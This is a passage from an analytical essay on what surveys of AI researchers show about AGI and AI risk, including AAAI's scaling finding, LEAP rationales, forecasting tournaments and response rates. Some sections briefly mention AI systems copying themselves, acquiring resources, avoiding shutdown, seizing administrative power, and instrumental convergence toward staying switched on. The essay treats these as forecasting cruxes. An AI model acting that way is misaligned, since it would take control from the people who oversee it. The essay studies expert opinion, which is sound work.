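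Each row includes the one above it, so his probability can only rise as he goes down the table. He might also give AGI an 85 percent chance of arriving by some route. On two of the three readings, Jonas would be among the 76 percent, although he thinks that AGI is coming and that today's methods together will probably produce it.

The wording AAAI published has no deadline either. Jonas could doubt that scaling will produce AGI within ten years but think it quite possible within fifty. It is also unclear how much new work "scaling up" allows, because larger systems usually need some redesign to run at all.

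### How unlikely "unlikely" is

In a 1964 essay, the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described how badly people can misunderstand one another when they use words for probabilities. In 1951 he and his colleagues had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed fixed meanings for such phrases, including about 30 percent for "probably not" and about 7 percent for "almost certainly not".

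The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define its terms. In its reports, "unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent and "very unlikely" means one below 10 percent. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to put numbers on sentences from those reports. The numbers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the definitions allow, even among readers who could look the definitions up. A 2014 study in 24 countries found much the same, but readers interpreted the words more accurately when the numbers were printed beside them. The readers in these studies were interpreting someone else's words, whereas AAAI's respondents picked their own. Kent's colleagues are a closer parallel because they had all endorsed one phrase while meaning very different things by it.

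A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on a forum for people who try to do the most good they can, argued that the 76 percent finding leaves "ample room" for a majority to see at least a 10 percent chance that the current paradigm will lead to AGI. The commenter considered that chance more than enough to justify preparing for AGI. In another exchange on the forum, one participant inferred that people who chose "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely" saw a chance above 10 percent. Another replied that people use these words too differently for that to be obvious.

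The commenter is right about a majority if more than half of respondents see at least a 10 percent chance that scaling will produce AGI. If all of the 24 percent who aren't doubters see at least that chance, just over 26 percent more of the respondents are needed, or about a third of the doubters. Assuming that "unlikely" mostly meant 10 percent or more and "very unlikely" meant less, the commenter is right if at least about a third of the doubters chose "unlikely." This seems plausible, but the 76 percent figure combines the two answers and can't confirm how many chose each.

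Some doubters give far lower probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, which scaling won't give to systems that learn slowly. The forecast covers AGI by any method within about seven years, so it isn't an answer to AAAI's question, but someone with this view would presumably choose "very unlikely", the same option as a colleague who meant 8 percent.

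The group's average belief could therefore vary a lot without changing the 76 percent figure. If the doubters gave scaling a 20 percent chance of producing AGI and everyone else gave it 70 percent, the average would be 32 percent. If the doubters gave it 2 percent instead, the average would be about 18 percent.

### What the press added

Several outlets changed the claim that respondents had doubted. Live Science and The Decoder replaced "current AI approaches" with language models, and TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* described the doubted plan as adding computing power and data to current models. These changes do limited harm, because scaling up all current approaches includes scaling up language models, and a person who doubts that the whole set will produce AGI should doubt that one part of it will. The narrower versions mislead mainly by suggesting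 that respondents had singled out language models for criticism.

In *Beyond big models*, an article published by IBM, Brodsky changed the finding in the other direction, writing that most of the researchers surveyed think deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can't reach AGI alone. That covers every deep-learning method yet to be invented. Respondents who expect a new kind of neural network to succeed where today's have failed would reject Brodsky's version, though they belong to the 76 percent.

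Barfield's article, written with the news agency AFP, used the result to support the claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. The survey supports him on that point but doesn't show that respondents share his reasons or his preferred alternative. Barfield also takes the respondents to represent most academics in the field, although some were company researchers and all had chosen to reply.

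Some press coverage also made the finding sound more definite than it was. Gizmodo reported respondents as saying that scaling "will not be sufficient", without mentioning probability. The headline of *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) goes further, reporting that 76 percent of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". The article's text limits the claim to existing technology, but anyone who read only the headline would think that three quarters of the field had given up on AGI.

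"Dead end", which both Live Science and Landymore use, adds the claim that further scaling is useless. Respondents may instead have thought that scaling is necessary but not enough. A researcher who believes AGI will take a thousand times more computing power plus two new ideas would answer "unlikely" and still want the data centres built. Gizmodo's "wrong path" similarly turns a forecast into advice for the field.

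Landymore's headline also claims that a majority of researchers say the industry is pouring billions into this dead end. Landymore reasons that AI developers all claim AGI as their final aim, so the money has been misspent if scaling won't reach it. But investors can profit without AGI. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, told Live Science that the industry was betting on valuable uses of the technology, and that he expected some companies to be "wildly successful" even if many failed. RTInsights' headline for the same survey, *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, is nearly opposite in tone.

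The 76 percent figure often appears next to another, 79 percent. That is the share who disagreed that the "current perception of AI capabilities" matches reality, or about 135 people, because only 36 percent of respondents answered the questions on that theme. Live Science attributes the figure to the survey's respondents in general and offers reasons for it, including the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek with cheaper models. Disagreeing could mean that people think too highly of AI or not highly enough. Most of those who answered probably meant too highly, because 74 percent of them also said that hype drives the direction of research. But Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter of the report, told Gizmodo that most of the public and even the scientific community underestimate the best systems, so he could have disagreed with the statement too.

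### The panel's reasons and the respondents' reasons

A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report with some outside contributors. Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, lists the parts of each chapter, from main takeaways through history and research challenges to a separate part on community opinion. Only that last part covers the survey, and it gives the AGI result without any explanations from respondents, though the ethics chapter summarises some written comments. At about the same time, the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American research body, held roundtables with AI researchers for its own report. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) attributes its ideas to its authors and not to the people they spoke with. Most press coverage of AAAI's survey did not make that distinction.

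The Decoder, for example, follows the 76 percent figure with a list of shortcomings that "the study's researchers" found in current AI. Systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, lack a structured memory of past events, and are weak at reasoning about causes and at dealing with the physical world. This list comes from the panel's part of the report, though a reader could easily take it as the respondents' reasons for doubting scaling.

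Even the people who worked on the AGI chapter may not have agreed on them. AAAI lists Peter Norvig of Google as a contributor to the chapter. *Position* notes that he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote in 2023 that current language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI.

Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, gave journalists two separate reasons for doubt. He told New Scientist, in a remark quoted by Landymore, that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. This concerns only the narrow reading of scaling, and longer reasoning or better training might still restore progress. He told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass in one direction only, and that such circuits need to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. If that is correct, it counts against a much wider range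 of methods. Live Science attributes this argument to "the survey experts", but it quotes only Russell and Dietterich, another panel member.

Brodsky similarly presents the need for structured reasoning as the surveyed researchers' argument before turning to Francesca Rossi, who led the panel and works at IBM. Rossi thinks that neural networks recognise statistical patterns without understanding concepts, and that AI should combine them with structured reasoning, as one of IBM's projects tries to do.

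The survey contains one clue that many respondents agree with her. When asked how much symbolic AI is needed for human-level reasoning, 61.8 percent said at least half. But the question was part of the reasoning theme, which probably attracted people who work on symbolic methods, and 79 percent of those who chose the theme said it was relevant to their research. AAAI could compare each person's answers under the two themes to see whether the people who think more symbolic AI is needed are also the ones who doubt scaling, but this wouldn't show whether one view led to the other.

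### What progress since March 2025 shows

AI has improved greatly since respondents gave these answers. Live Science reported in 2025 that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released it that August. Rossi told Brodsky that models that solved olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Whether the improvement shows that the 76 percent were wrong depends on what produced it. Developers can spend more computing power on a model or find better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Landymore notes that by the time the survey came out, DeepSeek's model could already compete with the leading Western chatbots, reportedly at a fraction of their training cost. So a strong new model doesn't by itself show that scaling worked.

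For respondents who took "scaling" to mean more computing power with unchanged methods, progress from better methods is poor evidence against their doubts. They could even cite it as some support, since they thought more computing power alone would not be enough. That support would be limited, because extra computing power may also have contributed a great deal.

On the broadest reading, progress from better methods can count as evidence against the doubters' view. Developers were already using reinforcement learning and longer reasoning in March 2025, and if the models of 2026 rely on improved versions of those methods, then current approaches have gone further than many people expected. Whether an improved method is still a "current approach" is partly subjective. Engineers might disagree, for example, about whether a training technique that needs a tenth of the computing power is a refinement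 or a new approach.

Computing power and better methods are also hard to separate, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and more computers let them run more experiments. Suppose a company buys ten times as many machines, uses most of them for experiments, and reaches AGI with a training method found in those experiments. An investor would say that scaling had worked, while a respondent who had answered "very unlikely" could credit the new method.

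A clean test would require someone to scale up only the methods available in March 2025. Companies have little reason to do this when better methods cost less.

The panel's list of shortcomings is easier to check. If new models can learn continuously and remember past events in a structured way, two of the panel's objections no longer apply, whatever the methods are called. That would give the panel a reason to change its mind, but it would give the respondents one only if they had doubted scaling on the same grounds.

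## Studies that collect reasons, and how far to trust them

AAAI did not ask its respondents why they doubted scaling, but other projects have asked people to explain their views on AI. Their methods range from a single open question to weeks of organised argument. All of them collect stated reasons, which are the reasons people give when asked. These may differ from operative reasons, which are the considerations that produced the answer and which the person may never mention.

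### One open question

The least detailed method is an open-ended survey question. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in the UCL survey and received 3,718 non-blank answers. They first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

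No single worry dominated. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for only 3.4 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative dangers.

The 3.4 percent depends on where the team drew its lines. Several other categories hold answers that a different team might have filed under existential risk:

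| Category | Share of answers | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Letting AI make high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | AI taking over, human extinction |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and general |

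The five shares add up to 12 percent, but some answers are in more than one category, so the true share of people who gave at least one such answer is somewhere between 4 and 12 percent. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137 percent, so this overlap was common, even though respondents were asked for one thing. Not everyone in these rows was thinking of a catastrophe, but the answer in the last row describes something very close to the outcome in the AI Impacts survey, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and it isn't counted in the 3.4 percent.

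The small share of researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gives a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similar. The two questions measure different quantities, and neither result can be inferred from the other. Suppose 100 researchers each give extinction a 5 percent chance and political disinformation a 90 percent chance, and each names the harm they consider most likely. The median probability of extinction is 5 percent, and nobody names it as their greatest worry. Now suppose three researchers give extinction a 50 percent chance and name it, while the other 97 give it no chance. The median is zero, and 3 percent name extinction.

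The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. In 2023, 86 percent of them thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same group produced the 5 percent median. Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, in her experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction.

The two results are still in some tension. Someone who ranks dangers by multiplying probability by the number of deaths would count a 5 percent chance of extinction as about 400 million expected deaths, more than almost anything else on the list, and should name extinction. Either most researchers don't choose their greatest worry this way, or they don't treat the 5 percent as a number to act on. The surveys reached different people in different years, so it is hard to say more.

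An open question also misses things that people would choose if they saw them. In the 1970s, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser gave randomly chosen groups open and closed versions of the same question. When they asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5 percent picked "to think for themselves" from a list, but only 4.6 percent gave a similar answer without one. Lists distort answers too. In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and gave some of them a list of four problems that hardly anyone mentions unprompted. Only 2.4 percent of those asked the open question named any of the four, compared with 60 percent of those who saw the list, even though they were told they could name a different problem.

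The UCL survey offers a rough parallel. When researchers chose from a list of possible negative effects, the use of personal data without consent was among their three most common choices, but only 4.0 percent wrote about privacy in answer to the open question. The shares would have differed anyway, because the list let people choose several items and did not ask for their greatest worry. But some researchers may have left out privacy or extinction because it did not come to mind or seemed out of place in a university survey. Putting extinction on a list of greatest worries would probably raise its share above 3.4 percent, and it would be hard to say which figure was better.

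Respondents to the UCL survey mostly named a worry without explaining it. One published answer, "large-scale political manipulation", doesn't show whether the respondent thinks manipulation is likely, already happening or especially hard to stop.

### Explanations written with forecasts

LEAP asks panelists for a written rationale with every forecast. Murphy and colleagues report that the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of rationales, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words. Superforecasters wrote more, and 47 percent of their rationales were longer than 100 words, compared with 25 percent of experts'. The institute gives prizes for the best rationales, which are judged by people and language models. It keeps the judging criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their rationales to them.

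Its analysts then summarise the rationales for each question, usually by dividing the panel into high and low forecasters, listing the considerations each side raises, and quoting examples. One question was how well AI would do by the end of 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. The median expert predicted 75 percent. High forecasters cited rapid recent gains, the benefits of giving models more computing time for each problem, and the ease of rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics, since a computer can often check them. Low forecasters thought that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical data was scarce, and that language models weren't built for this kind of work.

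The two sides often read the same evidence in opposite ways. One expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the last three years "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. They roughly agree on what happened but disagree about how much it amounted to, which a survey that collected only numbers could not have shown.

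Rationales can also change how a forecast is interpreted. LEAP's fifth wave asked when AI would beat a superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033), and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many people who gave early dates also argued that the result wouldn't mean much. They wrote that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement, and that with enough AI systems taking the test, one would eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the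 quotations are still hard to reconcile with "bullish". They also differ from one another, since another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

In the fourth wave, on AI research and development, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists who agreed on a direction could still disagree deeply about the reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to greatly raise companies' revenue without any increase in staff. The two groups would react very differently to a fall in AI share prices.

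The question most relevant to AGI came in the eighth wave, in spring 2026, when LEAP asked what will enable or block AGI by 2040. Forecasting Research lists this question in its post on the wave, but the only AGI findings it reports there are probabilities and dates. Two earlier questions partly overlap with this one. In the first wave, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The institute turned their answers into a list of seven, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and a limited ability to keep learning, and asked in the second wave how many panelists would call each one serious in 2030. Schuman and Presser recommended starting with an open question and using the answers to write a list, so that the options come from respondents and not from the researcher's guesses.

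Some rationales explain less than they seem to. One expert expected AI's effects to be slow because major systems take longer than four or five years to change, at least until there is strong AGI, which the expert said we will not have by 2030. The argument depends on that forecast about AGI, but the expert gave no reason for it.

Unlike the UCL results, the summaries don't include counts. They describe a view as "common" or something as "often" cited by people with high forecasts, so a reader can't tell whether 15 people or 150 thought that mathematical data was scarce. Sorting panelists by forecast also hides those who accept the other side's arguments but still give a different forecast. A prize for good rationales encourages panelists to write good arguments, and one who took a date from a respected colleague has little to gain from saying so.

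A forecaster's stated reason can be wrong in ways that a number alone can't. One mathematician gave a low FrontierMath forecast after writing that language models only replicate patterns and would never excel at complex mathematics. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have refuted that reason, and anyone who based other forecasts on it should revise those too.

### Making opponents find their differences

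LEAP panelists explain their reasoning to an institute, whereas participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to explain theirs to people who disagreed. By Hadshar's count, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and each of their teams wrote up the main arguments its members had made.

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, exchanging arguments should bring their forecasts closer together. This happened among superforecasters but not among experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on the question of when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) fell by 42 percent for superforecasters' answers and rose by 207 percent for experts' answers. On a second question, about the date of advanced AI, the spread fell by 38 percent for superforecasters and rose by 35 percent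 for experts.

The figures for experts deserve some caution because only about a dozen experts answered the Bostrom question, and one person who moves a date by centuries can triple a standard deviation. The superforecasters' convergence is easier to believe, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they found one another's arguments convincing. They know that averaging forecasts tends to improve accuracy, so they had a good reason to move towards the group whatever its members had written.

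The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together, involving 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. A concerned group of specialists gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Participants read each other's arguments, debated them, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They concentrated on questions that events would settle by 2030. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of this work.

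Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

Even so, a question can matter a lot to both sides without bringing them together. Suppose evaluators find such a system, and the sceptics go from 0.12 to 1 percent while the concerned group goes from 20 to 30 percent. Both groups have changed their minds considerably, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 points to 29. The institute therefore measures both how far an answer would move a person and how far it would reduce a disagreement.

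Most of the gap came from expectations that could not be tested before 2030. Sceptics and the concerned group broadly agreed that very powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after that, including whether such systems would develop harmful goals and whether people would notice in time. This disagreement reflected a difference in method. Sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and how seldom predictions of doom come true, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments about machines more capable than people.

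When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), written after an interview with the institute's Ezra Karger, highlights this result. So a good part of the disagreement was about how soon things would go badly wrong and which outcomes count. A reader who saw just the figures of 20 percent and 0.12 percent would probably have guessed that only one group took AI seriously.

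### Asking what would change someone's mind

The institute tried a related method in interviews between May 2022 and October 2023. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which events would change that number substantially, excluding events the person thought less than 10 percent likely. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers.

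A branch of such a tree has to obey a simple rule. If U is extinction by 2100 and C is some earlier event, then:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent and the chance of some event at 10 percent. If the event would raise the extinction estimate to 38 percent, then its failure to happen must lower the estimate to 18 percent, because 0.10 × 38 + 0.90 × 18 = 20. The expert can expect to move by an average of 0.10 × 18 + 0.90 × 2 = 3.6 points. For an event that would raise the estimate to 90 percent but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the average move is about 0.14 points. McCaslin and colleagues use a different formula, but their measure also combines the size of a change with its likelihood.

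This rule makes the method stricter than asking for an explanation. A person who says "I would worry much more if AI started seizing control of things" must also say how likely that is, and worry a little less if it doesn't happen.

Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The most informative question, with 6.3 percent of the maximum possible score, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and be met with an ineffective response. The second, with 3.6 percent, was whether AI systems would take over administrative power by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting websites scored 0.3 percent. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from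 the websites.

Even the best question would fall far short of resolving the disagreement, which fits the result of the adversarial collaboration. Superforecasters also seemed to place more value on evidence of concrete harms, and experts on evidence of whether researchers had managed to align AI. McCaslin and colleagues call their evidence for this difference weak. All the experts in the study were highly concerned about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference might come from their views on risk or from their training as forecasters.

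The method is laborious. Learning what would change the minds of 24 people took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions. The superforecasters also had to judge many of the conditional probabilities very quickly.

### Interviews and familiarity with the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used a questionnaire to look for another kind of reason. He asked 111 AI experts which AI safety concepts they knew, which objections to the field they accepted, and how they reacted to some of its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control.

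Seventy-eight percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field suggests that people communicating AI safety should start by explaining its basic ideas.

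That advice assumes that unfamiliarity contributes to the lack of concern. The lack of concern could instead cause the unfamiliarity, since a researcher who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Experts might also know an idea without knowing its name. With a few minutes' thought, any engineer might see that a machine can't finish its job once someone turns it off. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the concepts to a random half of the unconcerned experts and asking both halves for their views a month later.

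Asking experts whether they have heard of a concept doesn't really test their knowledge of it either. Including a made-up safety concept among the real ones, like the invented law that Bishop and colleagues used, would show how many experts claim familiarity they can't have. A short quiz on each concept would test their knowledge better.

An interviewer can ask respondents what they meant, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies about the automation of AI research, publishing the results in 2026. Twenty of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that AI systems would next go from assisting with code to doing more and more of the research themselves. They disagreed about what would happen after that,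 and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

Interviews can only partly explain this last difference. Company researchers see unreleased models and may know more, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and their employers gain from that expectation. An interviewee can describe what they have seen at work much more easily than they can judge how far their colleagues' confidence has influenced them. With 25 people, the interviews also show the range of arguments better than how common each one is.

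AI Impacts collects reasoning before the survey goes out. Test respondents take the questionnaire while saying aloud what they think the questions mean and how they would answer them. This can catch misreadings that nobody would find in the finished data, such as the possible confusion of feasibility with adoption. LEAP could have benefited from more of this testing, since Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in American schools from their analysis after panelists interpreted it in opposing ways.

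However, the tests don't explain the survey's results. Only a small group of people talk aloud, and the thousands who later answer silently may read the questions differently.

### Whether people know their own reasons

All these methods except the familiarity questions rely on people's reports about their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such reports are often no better than guesses. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but from left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the shoppers chose each pair, so position clearly mattered. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the experimenters asked directly.

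Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their behaviour often pick a cause that seems plausible, rather than finding the actual cause by introspection. For example, shoppers might say they chose a pair of stockings for the quality of the knitting. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation suggested much the same causes as the participants.

Surveys about AGI show an effect similar to the one in the stockings example. In the AI Impacts survey, one group was asked for years and the other for probabilities, and their dates for an even chance of HLMI were 17 years apart, largely because of the question format. If the survey had asked for explanations, people in both groups would surely have written about computing power and missing breakthroughs, and nobody would have mentioned the format. LEAP's rationales are open to the same objection, because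 they can't reveal an influence that the panelist didn't notice.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report what they think, feel and intend, and doubted only their reports of what caused it. The UCL question asks what worries people, not why, so most of the objection doesn't apply to it. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people's explanations are often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Unlike a shopper choosing between identical stockings, who has nothing to reason about, a forecaster who spends ten minutes extending a trend has done something they can describe. The trend probably did shape the forecast, even if the format shifted it by some years.

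A Swedish experiment is more worrying for surveys. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 statements about moral principles or issues in the news. When participants turned the page, a hidden strip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard, which reversed the meaning of two statements. The ratings stayed the same, so participants appeared to have agreed with a statement they had rejected, or the reverse. The experimenters then asked them to read out some of the statements and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and many gave clear and coherent arguments for it.

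Those arguments can't have produced the original answers, because they supported the opposite ones. The effect, which the three researchers call choice blindness, threatens any method that records an answer first and asks for reasons afterwards, such as an interview about a completed questionnaire. It also casts doubt on quick agreement scales. If a respondent ticks "agree" that AGI is inevitable but would defend "disagree" two minutes later, a follow-up question would collect a fluent explanation of a view the respondent barely holds.

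LEAP is less vulnerable to this problem, though not immune. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, about seven to nine minutes per question, and people who spend that long on a forecast are more likely to notice if it has been changed. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had argued for their positions for weeks, so they were very unlikely to defend the other side's by mistake. But the experiment used moral statements, not forecasts, so how far it applies to either group is a guess. LEAP could test this by showing some panelists a slightly altered version of their last forecast, asking them to explain it, and telling them the truth afterwards.

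Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a narrower kind of report. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can accurately report their thoughts while they work on a task, because they are only putting into words what already has their attention. People asked for their reasons afterwards forget steps and fill in the gaps. Asking for explanations during the task makes people look for reasons they would not otherwise have needed, which can change what they do. A 2011 review of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supported the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did a task, while explaining their thinking as they went tended to improve it.

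This supports think-aloud testing more than any of the other methods, with one reservation about how AI Impacts does it. Its testers ask people to explain what they think a question means. That may lead test respondents to read "every task" more carefully than a busy researcher would, so the test may miss a problem that the real survey has. Ericsson and Simon would have asked them to say whatever came to mind. Even then, a person who settled on a number years ago can report only the number, and people can't report an influence they never noticed, such as the format.

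A stated reason can be useful even if it is a rationalisation. A reader making their own forecast can check the argument that mathematical data is scarce, whatever led the panelist to write it. Whether the reason actually shaped the panelist's forecast matters much more for predicting what the panelist will do next. If the forecast was low because data is scarce, a large new supply should raise it, but if scarcity was an afterthought, the panelist will find another obstacle.

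This also suggests a way to test stated reasons without relying on introspection. LEAP repeats some questions, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same one about AI's effect on society in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Analysts could check each person's first rationale for claims that events have since contradicted, and see whether the people who made those claims changed their forecasts more than others did. McCaslin and colleagues plan something similar for 2030, when some of their questions will have answers and they can compare how far people change their minds with how far they said they would, though much else will have changed by then. A faster test would be to pick a common reason, such as the lack of continual learning, show a random half of the panel a new result that bears on it, and compare the result's effect on the forecasts of people who had given that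 reason with its effect on those who hadn't.

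## Who answers, and how accurate past forecasts have been

People who cite a survey as evidence of what AI researchers expect assume that the respondents think much like the rest of the field. If they also plan around the forecast date, they assume that the field forecasts well. Neither assumption guarantees the other. Even a perfectly representative sample could give a date that is wrong by decades, because the field itself could be wrong.

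### Counting the replies

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives a response rate of 4 percent for the UCL survey and 15 percent for her own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, give its rate as 7.6 percent. Both UCL figures are correct, but they are based on different groups of people.

The UCL team listed 165,226 arXiv authors, emailed a random 99,516 of them and sent two reminders. Grace and colleagues emailed every author from their six venues for whom they could find an address. The percentages below are out of all the addresses each team emailed.

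| Stage | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started it | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished it | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted as respondents | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

O'Donovan and colleagues calculate the response rate with a standard formula that counts partial replies, dividing the number of people who started the survey by the number invited. Grace divides the number analysed by the number invited. The team analysed only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which excluded a fifth of the completed ones.

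Grace's 15 percent for her own survey counts everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4 percent she compares it with counts only people who finished the other survey. Her figure also leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work, which raises it from 13.8 percent. At matching stages, the AI Impacts survey still has the higher response rate, but by less than Grace's comparison suggests. Its rate is about twice the other survey's when counting people who started, and about two and a half times when counting people who finished.

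Neither response rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that implies a rate of about 10 percent for a mailing as large as theirs, and Bao and colleagues got 8 percent in their survey of AI scientists.

The teams also disagree about whom to ask. Grace objects that the UCL team chose its own population and was not transparent about how. The team's 2026 paper does name the four arXiv categories and the dates the team searched, and AI Impacts also chose its own population by selecting six venues. The AI Impacts list leaves out people who publish elsewhere, while UCL's includes social scientists who study AI. The AI Impacts group is probably better for judging how hard a technical problem is, and the UCL group is better for finding out what worries people who work with AI. Both lists miss company researchers who publish nothing, including some who know the most about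 unreleased models.

### The people who never replied

A low response rate does harm only if the people who stay away have different opinions. For any percentage in a survey, the error from non-response is:

error = share who did not reply × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

Suppose 50 percent of respondents agree with a statement, but only 40 percent of non-respondents would. The survey's figure is then 8.5 points too high if 15 percent of people reply, and 9.2 points too high if 7.6 percent reply. Doubling the response rate removes less than one point of error, so it matters more to attract people whose opinions would otherwise have kept them away.

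Grace and colleagues tried to reduce self-selection by paying respondents, which gives people a reason to answer even if AGI does not interest them. They first offered $50 to a random 5 percent of addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The paid group replied much more often, so the team offered $50 to everyone for a questionnaire that they estimated took a median of 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to accept or decline based on their views on risk. The UCL team paid nothing and assumes that some self-selection occurred.

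Although the invitation was vague, it named the organisers and linked to earlier editions. In 2022 Grace varied the affiliations and logos in her emails and saw no consistent effect on replies, although she says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of those mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research.

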